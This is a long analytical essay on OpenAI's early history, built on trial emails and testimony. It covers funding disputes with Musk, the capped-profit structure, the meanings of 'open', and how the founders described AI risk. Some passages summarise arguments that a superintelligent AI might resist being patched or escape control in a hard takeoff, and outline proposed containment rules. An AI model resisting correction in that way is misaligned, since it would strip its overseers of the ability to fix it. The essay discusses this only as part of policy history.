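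He thought a for-profit OpenAI would attract investors but saw three problems. Building a product would take attention away from research, the company might never catch up with Google, and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". He compared the plan to a rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage by selling cars with onboard computers and internet connections, and OpenAI would help build the second, a full self-driving system, within two or three years. Sales of self-driving cars would then pay for AI research.

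Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". He wrote that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

OpenAI says the proposed merger with Tesla came with an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would then grow exponentially. But Tesla's first duty was to its shareholders, and a merger would have given Musk much of the control that the others had refused him in September. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever had said in November that he did not want to be locked into a strategy that served only Tesla. Brockman testified that when Musk left, he told employees he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety. Brockman said Musk argued that there was no point in the sheep worrying about safety if the wolves did not.

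Karpathy's timetable was wrong, as Tesla did not have a full self-driving system by 2021. Its share price rose enormously anyway, so Tesla might have been able to pay for OpenAI by selling stock. But when Musk started a rival laboratory in 2023, he set it up as a separate company from Tesla.

### From "certain failure" to 0%

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He still saw two possible remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, but by the next morning he believed only the Tesla option could work. In November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the resources it needed.

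On 26 December Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman replied that OpenAI had a good plan and a path to the capital but was moving too slowly. Quartz reports that he later testified that Musk's email was "burned into my memory".

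OpenAI's later success does not contradict the literal wording of Musk's forecast, because OpenAI's resources did change dramatically. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Altman came to agree with Musk about the need for money, writing to him in October 2020 that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars".

Musk wrongly thought that only Tesla would provide it. Karpathy had considered Apple and Amazon as partners but did not mention Microsoft, which had offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016. Nine days before the 0% email, Altman had told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft.

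Musk was also wrong about the deadline. Altman had told him in the same message that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion, much less than the "billions per year" Musk had said OpenAI needed, and OpenAI released GPT-3 the next year.

Musk's third mistake is easier to excuse, because Altman devoted as much of his update to video games and robot hands as to language. For language, he hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" in 2019. A reader could not have guessed from this that language models would make OpenAI famous. But Musk's own habits also contributed to the mistake. He told Altman to "always overestimate competitors", which is a good way to motivate a team but makes any forecast too gloomy.

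### What scale costs

The founders wanted OpenAI to rival Google so that one company wouldn't control AGI, and their case for taking investment followed from that aim. By 2017, being roughly as strong as Google required billions of dollars' worth of computing. People who provide that much money usually want something in return, so OpenAI would have to take on obligations to other rich companies.

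In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million over three years, but wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" its products in return. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the demand. OpenAI could refuse in 2016 because it did not yet need anything like Google's computing power.

The weakest premise is that OpenAI had to match Google. It could have stayed small, studied safety and advised governments. The Charter rejects this option, saying that policy and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient" and that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. According to Axios, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, but how much OpenAI needed depends on whether it had to be at the cutting edge.

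### The capped-profit design

Altman proposed paying investors a return without giving them control. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest for a return of at most 50 times their money, apparently because they wanted access to the technology. A year later Altman sent Musk a draft announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that set the limit at 100 times for the first round, with lower limits expected for later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would own anything above that.

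A cap of 100 times the investment would rarely matter for an ordinary start-up, since very few investments ever do so well. It was meant for the case the founders expected, in which AGI would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff.

The non-profit's board governed the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The August 2018 term sheet warned investors that OpenAI might never make a profit and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

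These were serious protections, but they did not remove investors' strongest source of influence. A laboratory whose costs grow every year keeps needing new funding, and investors can set conditions on each round, whatever rights they had in the last one. OpenAI also needed income. In the 2019 draft it planned to focus on technology instead of commercial products and, apart from sidelines such as licensing, hoped to work out how to make money only after creating safe AGI. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. In 2025 it had $13 billion in revenue and spent $34 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

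### What became of the cap

OpenAI gave up the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. In its counterclaims that April, it had argued that the change would help it compete for capital and talent. The founders had accepted investors in 2019 for much the same reason.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old caps gave investors and staff the first $300 billion of profits and the non-profit the rest, and that the non-profit now owns a quarter of the company. If total profits come to $200 billion, the non-profit gets nothing under the old system and $50 billion under the new one. At $400 billion, it gets $100 billion either way. At $4 trillion, it gets $3.7 trillion under the old system but only $1 trillion under the new one. The change therefore helps the non-profit if OpenAI does moderately well, but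 leaves it with far less if OpenAI builds the kind of AGI the founders had in mind.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the non-profit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought $500 billion was plausible, but left the full calculation to others. OpenAI emphasises that the non-profit kept control of the company and a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Both sides could be right about the money, because a stake that large can still be worth much less than the rights it replaced.

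The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), is a rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding matters of safety and security. On other matters, such as prices, products and how fast to expand, they can also weigh the interests of shareholders, whose returns are no longer capped.

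## Openness as a public promise and as a private strategy

When Musk first sued in 2024, he accused OpenAI of becoming "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. Whether that broke a promise depends on what the founders had meant by "open". They used the word for three things:

- Publishing research, usually in a paper that explains how a system works. Another laboratory with enough skill and computing power can then rebuild it.
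- Releasing code or models, so that other people get the software itself. They can run it and change it, and the developer can't take it back.
- Sharing the benefits, for example through cheap access or by giving away profits. A developer can do this and still keep every technical detail secret.

A laboratory can choose one of these without the others. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people working on AI safety disagreed.

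### What OpenAI promised at its launch

In its launch post of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) made its firmest promise about benefits, saying it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It was more careful about research. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to release every system it built.

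The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied that wording on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December did not contain the word either, so somebody added it in the last three days before the launch and somebody later removed it. The removal may have been only a copy-edit to fix an awkward phrase. But "safely" was the only limit on distribution in the post, so readers of the current version will think the founders promised more than they did.

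Altman went much further in an interview that he and Musk gave the journalist Steven Levy for the launch. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes part of it. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy wrote in his article, which P2P Foundation's *Open AI* excerpts, that OpenAI "vows to make its results public".

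Altman had not planned to share everything. In June he had told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk had agreed. His November bylaws would have required the board's consent for dangerous releases. The articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December, committed OpenAI to distributing its technology for the public benefit only "when applicable", according to The Verge. Altman told the public in an interview that OpenAI would share even superhuman AI with everyone, although his own plan allowed the board to refuse. He may have been speaking loosely.

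Musk's private language was sometimes as sweeping as Altman's public language. He had meant to promise "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all" with the name "Freemind". The founders also expressed the ideal of openness in private, but they left out most of the exceptions when they talked to journalists.

### Writing for recruits

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email about the launch post that Musk sent to Altman on 8 December. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote, adding that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that".

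This was unfair to Brockman, who had told Musk two weeks earlier that the message mainly had to appeal to researchers, or at least to "the subset we want to hire". He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to become a leading institution. Musk had then asked for a post that appealed more to the general public.

Openness was a sensible thing to offer researchers, who build their reputations on published work. A researcher who spends five years on secret projects has little to show the next employer. OpenAI also needed to offer something besides money. Musk admitted in his draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version changed this to "the work is difficult", but kept the next sentence, which expressed the hope that the goal and the structure matter most "to the best in the field",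 almost unchanged.

A promise of openness can be sincere and still help attract staff. It becomes a problem if the employer expects to withdraw it and recruits don't know that. If OpenAI followed Altman's plan to have employment contracts mention the rule about dangerous releases, recruits learned more about the limits on openness than the public did.

### Hassabis's warning and Alexander's essay

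Hassabis emailed Musk on 2 January 2016 about the many interviews in which Musk, Altman and their colleagues had been praising the open-sourcing of AI (Internal Tech Emails, *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk*, 2026). He presumed Musk realised that this was not "some sort of panacea" for safety. He wrote that there were many good arguments that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?" for the more obvious arguments, a post the blogger Scott Alexander had published on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. He also mentioned "other important considerations" without naming any, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

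Alexander imagines a race between two builders of AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and tests his system for as long as he needs to. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first.

1. Skipping the safety work is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any race in which the two start level.
2. Dr. Good can afford to be careful only if he is well ahead, which might happen if the best researchers join him.
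3. If he publishes what he learns, he loses his lead. Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.
4. In a hard takeoff, an AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond people within a month. Nobody would have time to correct a mistake or build a second AI to contain the first.
5. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI develops.

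The fourth step depends on a hard takeoff, which Alexander supports mainly by analogy with evolution. Going from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears took about twenty million years, but going from spears to nuclear weapons took only a few tens of thousands. He suggests that once researchers have the basic principles of an animal mind, they may reach a superhuman one largely by adding neurons. The analogy is a reason to expect progress to speed up, but it is weak evidence that the last stretch would take weeks.

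Alexander also thinks the founders should have asked whether anyone could control a superintelligent AI, rather than who would use it. If Google's maps send a driver off a cliff, Google can quietly patch them, but a system smarter than its makers might resist the patch. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow might not show how a superhuman one would behave. Levy had asked whether openness would help "Dr. Evil". Alexander answered that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

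Alexander accepts that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness is useful because it stops one owner from gaining too much power. But he considers extinction a far greater danger, and he argues that the founders face a dilemma. Someone could use AI to overpower a government only in a hard takeoff, when AI improves too fast for the government to react, but that is also when giving everyone the research is most dangerous. The argument is clever but incomplete, because a company could also gain power over several years with the government's cooperation, or the government could seize power itself.

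### Sutskever's answer

Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman within six minutes, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He began with a fair summary of the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

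He did not dispute any of this. He thought OpenAI should "start being less open" as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after Hassabis's email. The published emails contain no reply to Hassabis and no comment from Altman or Brockman.

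Sutskever's plan meets part of Alexander's objection. If OpenAI stops publishing before its research becomes dangerous, Dr. Amoral cannot download the final design. The hardware condition also helps, since it rules out a lone enthusiast with a laptop. Hibbard (2016) relied on a similar point in his March reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing, and worried more about big secret projects than about open code. But one of the few organisations with that much hardware was Google, which OpenAI's founders trusted least.

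The plan has a serious timing problem, because in a hard takeoff the last safe moment to stop publishing may look like any other month. Sutskever gave no test for when AI was close and did not propose that anyone outside OpenAI judge. OpenAI also could not take back what it had already published. The following month, he wrote that AI lacked key ideas, and ideas spread through papers. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's published results made it easier to create more competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety. Karpathy warned Musk in 2018 that Google could copy OpenAI's published results as well.

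"Unscrupulous" and "amoral" also differ, though less obviously. Alexander's Dr. Amoral need not be wicked, only less worried or more hurried than Dr. Good. Keeping research away from bad people does not stop a decent laboratory from rushing because it is afraid of losing, and OpenAI could become such a laboratory itself.

Sutskever's reason for staying open in the meantime is more telling. When someone privately challenged openness on safety grounds, he defended it only as a way to hire people, whereas Altman publicly defended it as a safety measure, because many AIs could restrain a dangerous one. Sutskever's short email may not list all his reasons, and Altman had told Musk privately in June that distributing AI widely seemed the safest future. But recruitment was a real part of the strategy, and it does not appear in the launch post or in Altman's answers to Levy.

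### The answers for *Wired*

The safety exception was less of a secret. On 21 March 2016 Brockman sent Musk two answers he had drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*. The first addressed whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in all cases. Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

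This is Sutskever's position of 2 January without the point about recruiting. It is also a little softer, since "not immediately" could mean a delay of months. Brockman was willing to say it to a national magazine, so he was evidently not trying to hide that OpenAI might withhold something dangerous.

*Wired* printed neither answer. Its profile of OpenAI, published at the end of April, said the laboratory would eventually share "most---if not all" of its research, which may reflect the fact-checker's correspondence. Brockman acknowledged in the article that OpenAI would not release everything, but his reasons were that researchers like to develop an idea before publishing it and that some code would not be ready. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the danger of sharing research with bad actors. He also wondered how OpenAI would differ from Google or Facebook if it held research back. Readers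 therefore learned that OpenAI's openness had limits, but they saw the safety argument presented as an outsider's criticism, even though Brockman had already accepted it.

OpenAI later stated the exception publicly. On an early mission page, it wrote that it expected "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns", and in its 2018 Charter it said it expected to publish less. In written testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee in November 2016, Brockman described the mission as building safe AI and ensuring "that its benefits are distributed to everyone", which is the meaning of "open" that Sutskever had given Musk privately.

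### Google's policy staff

In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy people wanted to talk to him. They were apparently afraid that OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". Brockman intended to reassure them. "We don't have a problem with people keeping things proprietary," he wrote, adding that it was fine to make money from AI and that OpenAI might have revenue one day. The Verge reports that Musk replied by asking who had called from Google.

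In the launch post, OpenAI described its own intentions and did not call closed AI wrong, so this exchange does not contradict it. But a good deal of the founders' appeal came from the contrast with Google. Altman had told Levy that OpenAI's AI would be usable by everyone "instead of useable by, say, just Google". Five months later, Brockman was ready to tell Google privately that its secrecy was no problem. The exchange also slightly weakens Musk's testimony that he wanted an open-source opposite to Google, but only slightly, because he neither endorsed nor rejected Brockman's line.

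### What Musk had agreed to

In its first reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) cited Musk's "Yup" as proof that he understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The post's main text quotes Sutskever's email but stops just before the part about recruitment, which makes the email look more principled than it was. OpenAI was hardly concealing that part, since the full passage was public by the next day, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog (Willison, 2024).

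OpenAI was right on the narrow point that Musk had agreed twice, in writing, that it could keep dangerous research to itself. His one-word reply, sent within five minutes, would be weak evidence alone, but he also approved Brockman's much clearer answer in March.

Neither email gave him a reason to expect OpenAI to keep secrets for money. Sutskever argued for being less open because of unsafe AI, and OpenAI promised on its mission page not to "keep information private for private benefit". OpenAI could answer that its income pays for the mission and is therefore not a private benefit, but that is harder to accept once investors share in the income, and it would justify almost any trade secret.

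In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and sold others access to the model online. The next month Musk told Altman that OpenAI should "at least change the name". In August 2025 OpenAI let anyone download the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but it still keeps the weights of its most capable models private.

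## Catastrophic risk in the emails and in public statements

On 25 February 2015, three months before he suggested a laboratory to Musk, Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was never as blunt in his published emails to Musk, which were mostly about who should build AGI, who would pay for it and who would sit on the board.

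The OpenAI founders were at least as frank in public as in their private emails about the risk of losing control of AGI, but they were franker in private about the concentration of power, especially when that power would be their own.

### Altman's two blog posts

Altman argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people need, and might wipe people out without malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He also thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical". He considered an engineered virus a more certain danger, but one unlikely to kill every human.

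That post was about loss of control. In early March he added deliberate misuse. In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the United States and all other governments to regulate superhuman AI. The rules should cover both malevolent people, who might attack financial markets or air traffic control, and the "accident" case, in which an AI acts unpredictably. He proposed five things:

- Regulators would look for groups building such systems, and companies would periodically show them what their AI could do.
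- Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code.
- The first superhuman AI would have to avoid harming humanity. It could detect rival systems but not act against them, and otherwise it could have no effect on the world.
- Groups that complied would get generous research funding, above all for safety work.
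- Governments would start on a long-term plan for living alongside such machines.

Altman expected the safeguards to stop only honest mistakes, and he admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules for the first AI.

He didn't discuss the possibility that a company could keep control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else. His third proposal would have ruled this out anyway, because nobody can seize power with a system that has no effect on the world. By June he wanted to use the first general AI for "individual empowerment" instead.

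The plan Altman sent Musk that month also lacked the other safeguards. He wanted governments to make developers isolate their computers and accept outside review, but he proposed a board of five for his own laboratory. In his defence, he had promised Musk to support all regulation, and a laboratory with no staff had nothing to isolate. But he could have invited outside reviewers without a law, and his November plan, which covered details such as employment contracts, did not mention them either.

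### The letter on regulation

Altman and Musk had intended to make the case for regulation to the US government together. According to Musk's original *Complaint* (2024), Altman asked him in March 2015 to help draft an open letter to the government, and the two began approaching possible signatories.

Hassabis heard about the letter in April and contacted Musk. Musk told him that regulation, "If done well", might "accelerate AI in the long term". Without it, he argued, an AI might cause great harm, and a ban on research could follow. Musk may have chosen this argument because Hassabis wanted AI research to continue. Five days after contacting Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Musk's lawyers call that board a façade meant to slow regulation.

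On 24 June Altman proposed a delay of his own. In the last of five points in an email to Musk, which Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces, he wrote that "the right plan with the regulation letter is to wait" until the laboratory was under way. He would then release the letter with a message like "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot ..." the constraints the world needs. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and he expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk agreed to the whole email.

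The message would have been slightly misleading. Readers would have thought that starting a laboratory had led Altman to think about regulation, but in fact he had published detailed proposals in March and begun the letter before he suggested the laboratory. They also would not have known that Musk had helped with the letter.

Waiting made some sense, because a call for limits is more convincing from someone whose own work would be restricted than from an investor. It also let the laboratory hire staff and choose its structure before any new rules arrived, an advantage Altman did not mention. The email doesn't show which consideration mattered more to him. His opinion was public on his blog, but he was willing to postpone acting on it.

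Altman may never have released the regulation letter. Musk's lawyers wrote in the *Complaint* that it came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures. The date and number match a different letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which supported research on making AI beneficial, so the lawyers seem to have confused the two. The institute had announced its letter on 11 January, two months before Altman approached Musk about theirs (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). None of the founders' published emails mentions the regulation letter again, and OpenAI did not call for regulation in its launch post that December.

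### Musk's warnings

Musk had been warning people about AI for longer than the others. According to the *Complaint*, he became worried after Hassabis stressed the technology's dangers in a 2012 conversation. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes a similar line of his, "our greatest existential threat". In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

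Musk described the risk in much the same way in private. In November 2015 he told Altman he would give the new laboratory as much time as was useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". Field adds that he expected his involvement to shock many people but felt he couldn't be "lukewarm about this". The word "potentially" is a little more cautious than his public wording, but he backed the belief with tens of millions of dollars.

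Musk was less consistent about whether OpenAI itself might add to the danger. In April 2016 he told Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI wanted to develop safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". That same month he drafted a statement for Maureen Dowd of *The New York Times*, in which he called AI a double-edged sword and presented OpenAI as the remedy. His private remark acknowledged that OpenAI might make things worse, but it was an aside in an email asking to buy a computer, so it shows little more than that the thought had occurred to him.

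The statement for Dowd also conflated the two dangers. Musk's example of AI going wrong was a Microsoft chatbot that had recently turned "incredibly negative", and his solution was to distribute AI's power widely. Wide distribution might keep one company from dominating the rest, but it would not correct a system that behaves badly.

On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. In the same week Sutskever asked him for more than eight times as many GPUs, and he and Brockman discussed whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit. Two months later Musk was asking for a majority of the shares in a company that would build AGI. He could consistently want both regulation and a fast laboratory of his own, since the rules would slow competitors too, but the governors would probably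 have wanted to know about the shares.

His public message has hardly changed since. In April 2026 he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and contrasted a *Terminator* future with a *Star Trek* one (Fortune, 2026).

### Brockman and the "moral high ground"

Late on 31 January 2018, Brockman answered Musk's warning that OpenAI was heading for certain failure. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into "the safety/control problem", give governments policy advice they could trust, and "be perceived as a place that provides public good to the research community".

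Brockman wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. People who used this Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was preferable to dying in a nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI would rather let someone else build AGI than risk everyone's life to build it first. Four months earlier, he and Sutskever had told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Now he treated extinction as the worse danger, and this is the clearest ranking of the two in the correspondence. The positions are consistent, since a dictatorship, unlike extinction, might end one day.

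People who believe in a cause also use it to raise money and recruit, so calling the moral high ground a "tool" need not be cynical. Brockman's plans are better evidence of how seriously he took safety. Besides the custom chips and the data centre, he wanted OpenAI to build the best software team within three years, to work on algorithms, public demonstrations and safety. He set targets for total staff but not for how many would work on safety.

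He nevertheless believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The published text of the email does not explain how. Nobody had solved safety by January 2021, and the methods for controlling AI systems are still imperfect. The forecast was also convenient for raising money. Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. A donor who accepted both estimates could pay for rapid expansion in good conscience, provided AGI took more than three years to arrive.

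Although the email was private, it isn't necessarily a neutral record of what Brockman thought. He was writing to a donor who cared about the danger and who had threatened that afternoon to reduce his involvement to near zero, so he had as much reason to sound serious about safety as he would have had in a press release.

In public he made a similar point more gently. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" and that the goal was "to make sure it goes well for the world". He had told Musk that the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI". The two statements are compatible, but someone who had heard only the public one would have underestimated how much he wanted OpenAI to win. After Altman's testimony in 2026, Axios concluded that the trial had shown how hard it is for any AI leader to claim the moral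 high ground.

### Sutskever's omissions

Sutskever understood the technical danger best. In January 2016 he explained to the others how an unsafe AI might undergo a hard takeoff. In the September 2017 letter, he and Brockman compared their own silence about Musk's control to "the attitude of AI experts who don't think that AI safety is an issue" because those experts don't really expect to build AGI. The comparison is good because in both cases people neglect a problem that arises only if they succeed.

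Two months before that, he had listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results every year, more GPUs, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. None of them was safety research. He was asking for money, and chips cost more than safety researchers, so the list may reflect the budget more than his priorities. In the same email, he reported on work to stop people fooling AI systems with altered images. The month before he sent it, OpenAI and DeepMind had also published joint safety research on training AI from human judgements of its behaviour, which Sutskever's updates to Musk do not mention.

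Sutskever was more expansive with the staff. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017, testified that Sutskever used to climb on tables to give speeches about the coming science-fiction future (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

### The Charter and its draft

Ten weeks after Brockman's email, OpenAI made a public promise in its Charter that matched his "better red than dead" outlook. Altman had sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018 and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the published version on 10 April.

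OpenAI changed very little between the draft and the final version. It promised to minimise conflicts of interest "diligently" instead of "assiduously", and added a short preface saying that "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain". The only substantive change was to the definition of AGI. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable "creative" work. OpenAI dropped "creative", so a system now had to outperform people at most routine work as well, which presumably puts AGI further off. The definition later mattered to OpenAI's business because, according to the *Complaint*, Microsoft's 2020 licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. There is no evidence that anyone foresaw this in April 2018.

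OpenAI still promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise was meant to leave time for safety, since a leading laboratory can pause for testing without losing its lead if its closest competitor has promised to stop and help. But the leader has to believe the promise, and the wording gave OpenAI several ways to avoid keeping it. OpenAI would decide whether the other project shared its values, estimate that project's chances of success from outside, and work out the details case by case.

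DeepMind was the obvious candidate for the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. But less than seven months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had written that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, so they would have had trouble calling his laboratory value-aligned. If they didn't, OpenAI would have remained free to race against the competitor Musk expected to get there first. Nobody raised this in the published emails about the Charter.

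OpenAI's promise to step aside weakened over time. When it announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI said it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing. It was brave to tell investors this, but willingness is weaker than a commitment, and a laboratory that merges with the leader keeps a place in the winning project. OpenAI's directors did discuss a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but they did so because they had dismissed Altman. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to index.vn.

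OpenAI's tone was different again in Washington. On 18 April 2018, eight days after The Next Web's report, Clark (2018) told a House subcommittee that he would concentrate on ethics, jobs, and the measurement and forecasting of AI progress, recommending these as areas where success would keep the United States "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI". Measurement does help people anticipate dangerous systems, but Clark introduced his evidence by talking about competitiveness, whereas the Charter had warned of a race without time for safety.

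### The "jackass" meeting

The strongest evidence that Musk wanted to race comes from a February 2018 meeting that none of the published emails describes. Explaining to 50 or 60 OpenAI employees why he was leaving, he said Tesla would be hiring from the same pool of researchers and indicated that he lacked confidence in OpenAI's path.

Achiam, then a young safety researcher and now OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury about his exchange with Musk in May 2026. Musk was afraid of what would happen if DeepMind built AGI first, and it sounded to Achiam as though Musk wanted to build it "very fast" himself. Achiam testified that he objected because nobody knew then whether AI might improve overnight to the point where it could "take over the world", and racing under those conditions seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless". KTVU quotes him as saying that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

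Musk denied calling anyone a jackass but said he might have said something like "don't be a jackass". Achiam's colleagues gave him a trophy shaped like the back half of a donkey and inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, presented it at the next meeting. The jurors heard about the trophy but did not see it, because the judge would not allow that unless Musk's lawyers gave OpenAI a reason to introduce it (Lopatto, 2026, *Behold, the Elon Musk jackass trophy*).

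The trophy is good evidence that Musk used the word, because nobody in 2018 was preparing for this trial, but it is weaker evidence of what he proposed. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, and he was giving his impression of a tense argument eight years earlier. A text Musk sent Zilis that month supports part of Achiam's account. Musk wrote that he would "actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla", so he did mean to compete for researchers. Brockman, who was a defendant, also testified that Musk dismissed safety as pointless for the sheep if the wolves ignored it, which fits Achiam's account.

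If Achiam is right, Musk ranked the dangers in the reverse order from the ranking Brockman had sent him a few weeks earlier. Musk would risk losing control of AGI to keep the wrong person from having it. That position is coherent for someone who is sure the other side will be careless or cruel, but it isn't what he had told the governors in July.

### Whether they hid their fears

The comparison below separates the two dangers. For Sutskever, the public column is based on the Charter, OpenAI's collective statement, which may not reflect his own emphasis.

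| Founder and danger | In private | In public | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, loss of control | Safety should be "a first-class requirement" (2015) | Probably the greatest threat to humanity (2015) | Blunter in public |
| Altman, concentration of power | Someone other than Google should be first; five people decide hard cases (2015) | AI should be available to everyone (2015) | Partial: no mention of the five |
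| Musk, loss of control | "Potentially" the biggest near-term existential threat (2015) | The greatest existential threat | Close |
| Musk, concentration of power | Fears DeepMind; wants initial control himself (2016–2017) | No one company or person should control AI (2016) | Close on rivals, poor on himself |
| Brockman, loss of control | Winning doesn't matter "if everyone dies" (2018) | The mission is for AGI to go well | Close, but milder in public |
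| Brockman, concentration of power | Musk could become a dictator (2017) | Everyone should share the benefits (2016) | Poor |
| Sutskever, loss of control | An unsafe AI could undergo a hard takeoff (2016) | A late race could leave no time for safety (2018) | Close |
| Sutskever, concentration of power | Musk could become a dictator (2017) | OpenAI will not help to "unduly concentrate power" (2018) | Partial |

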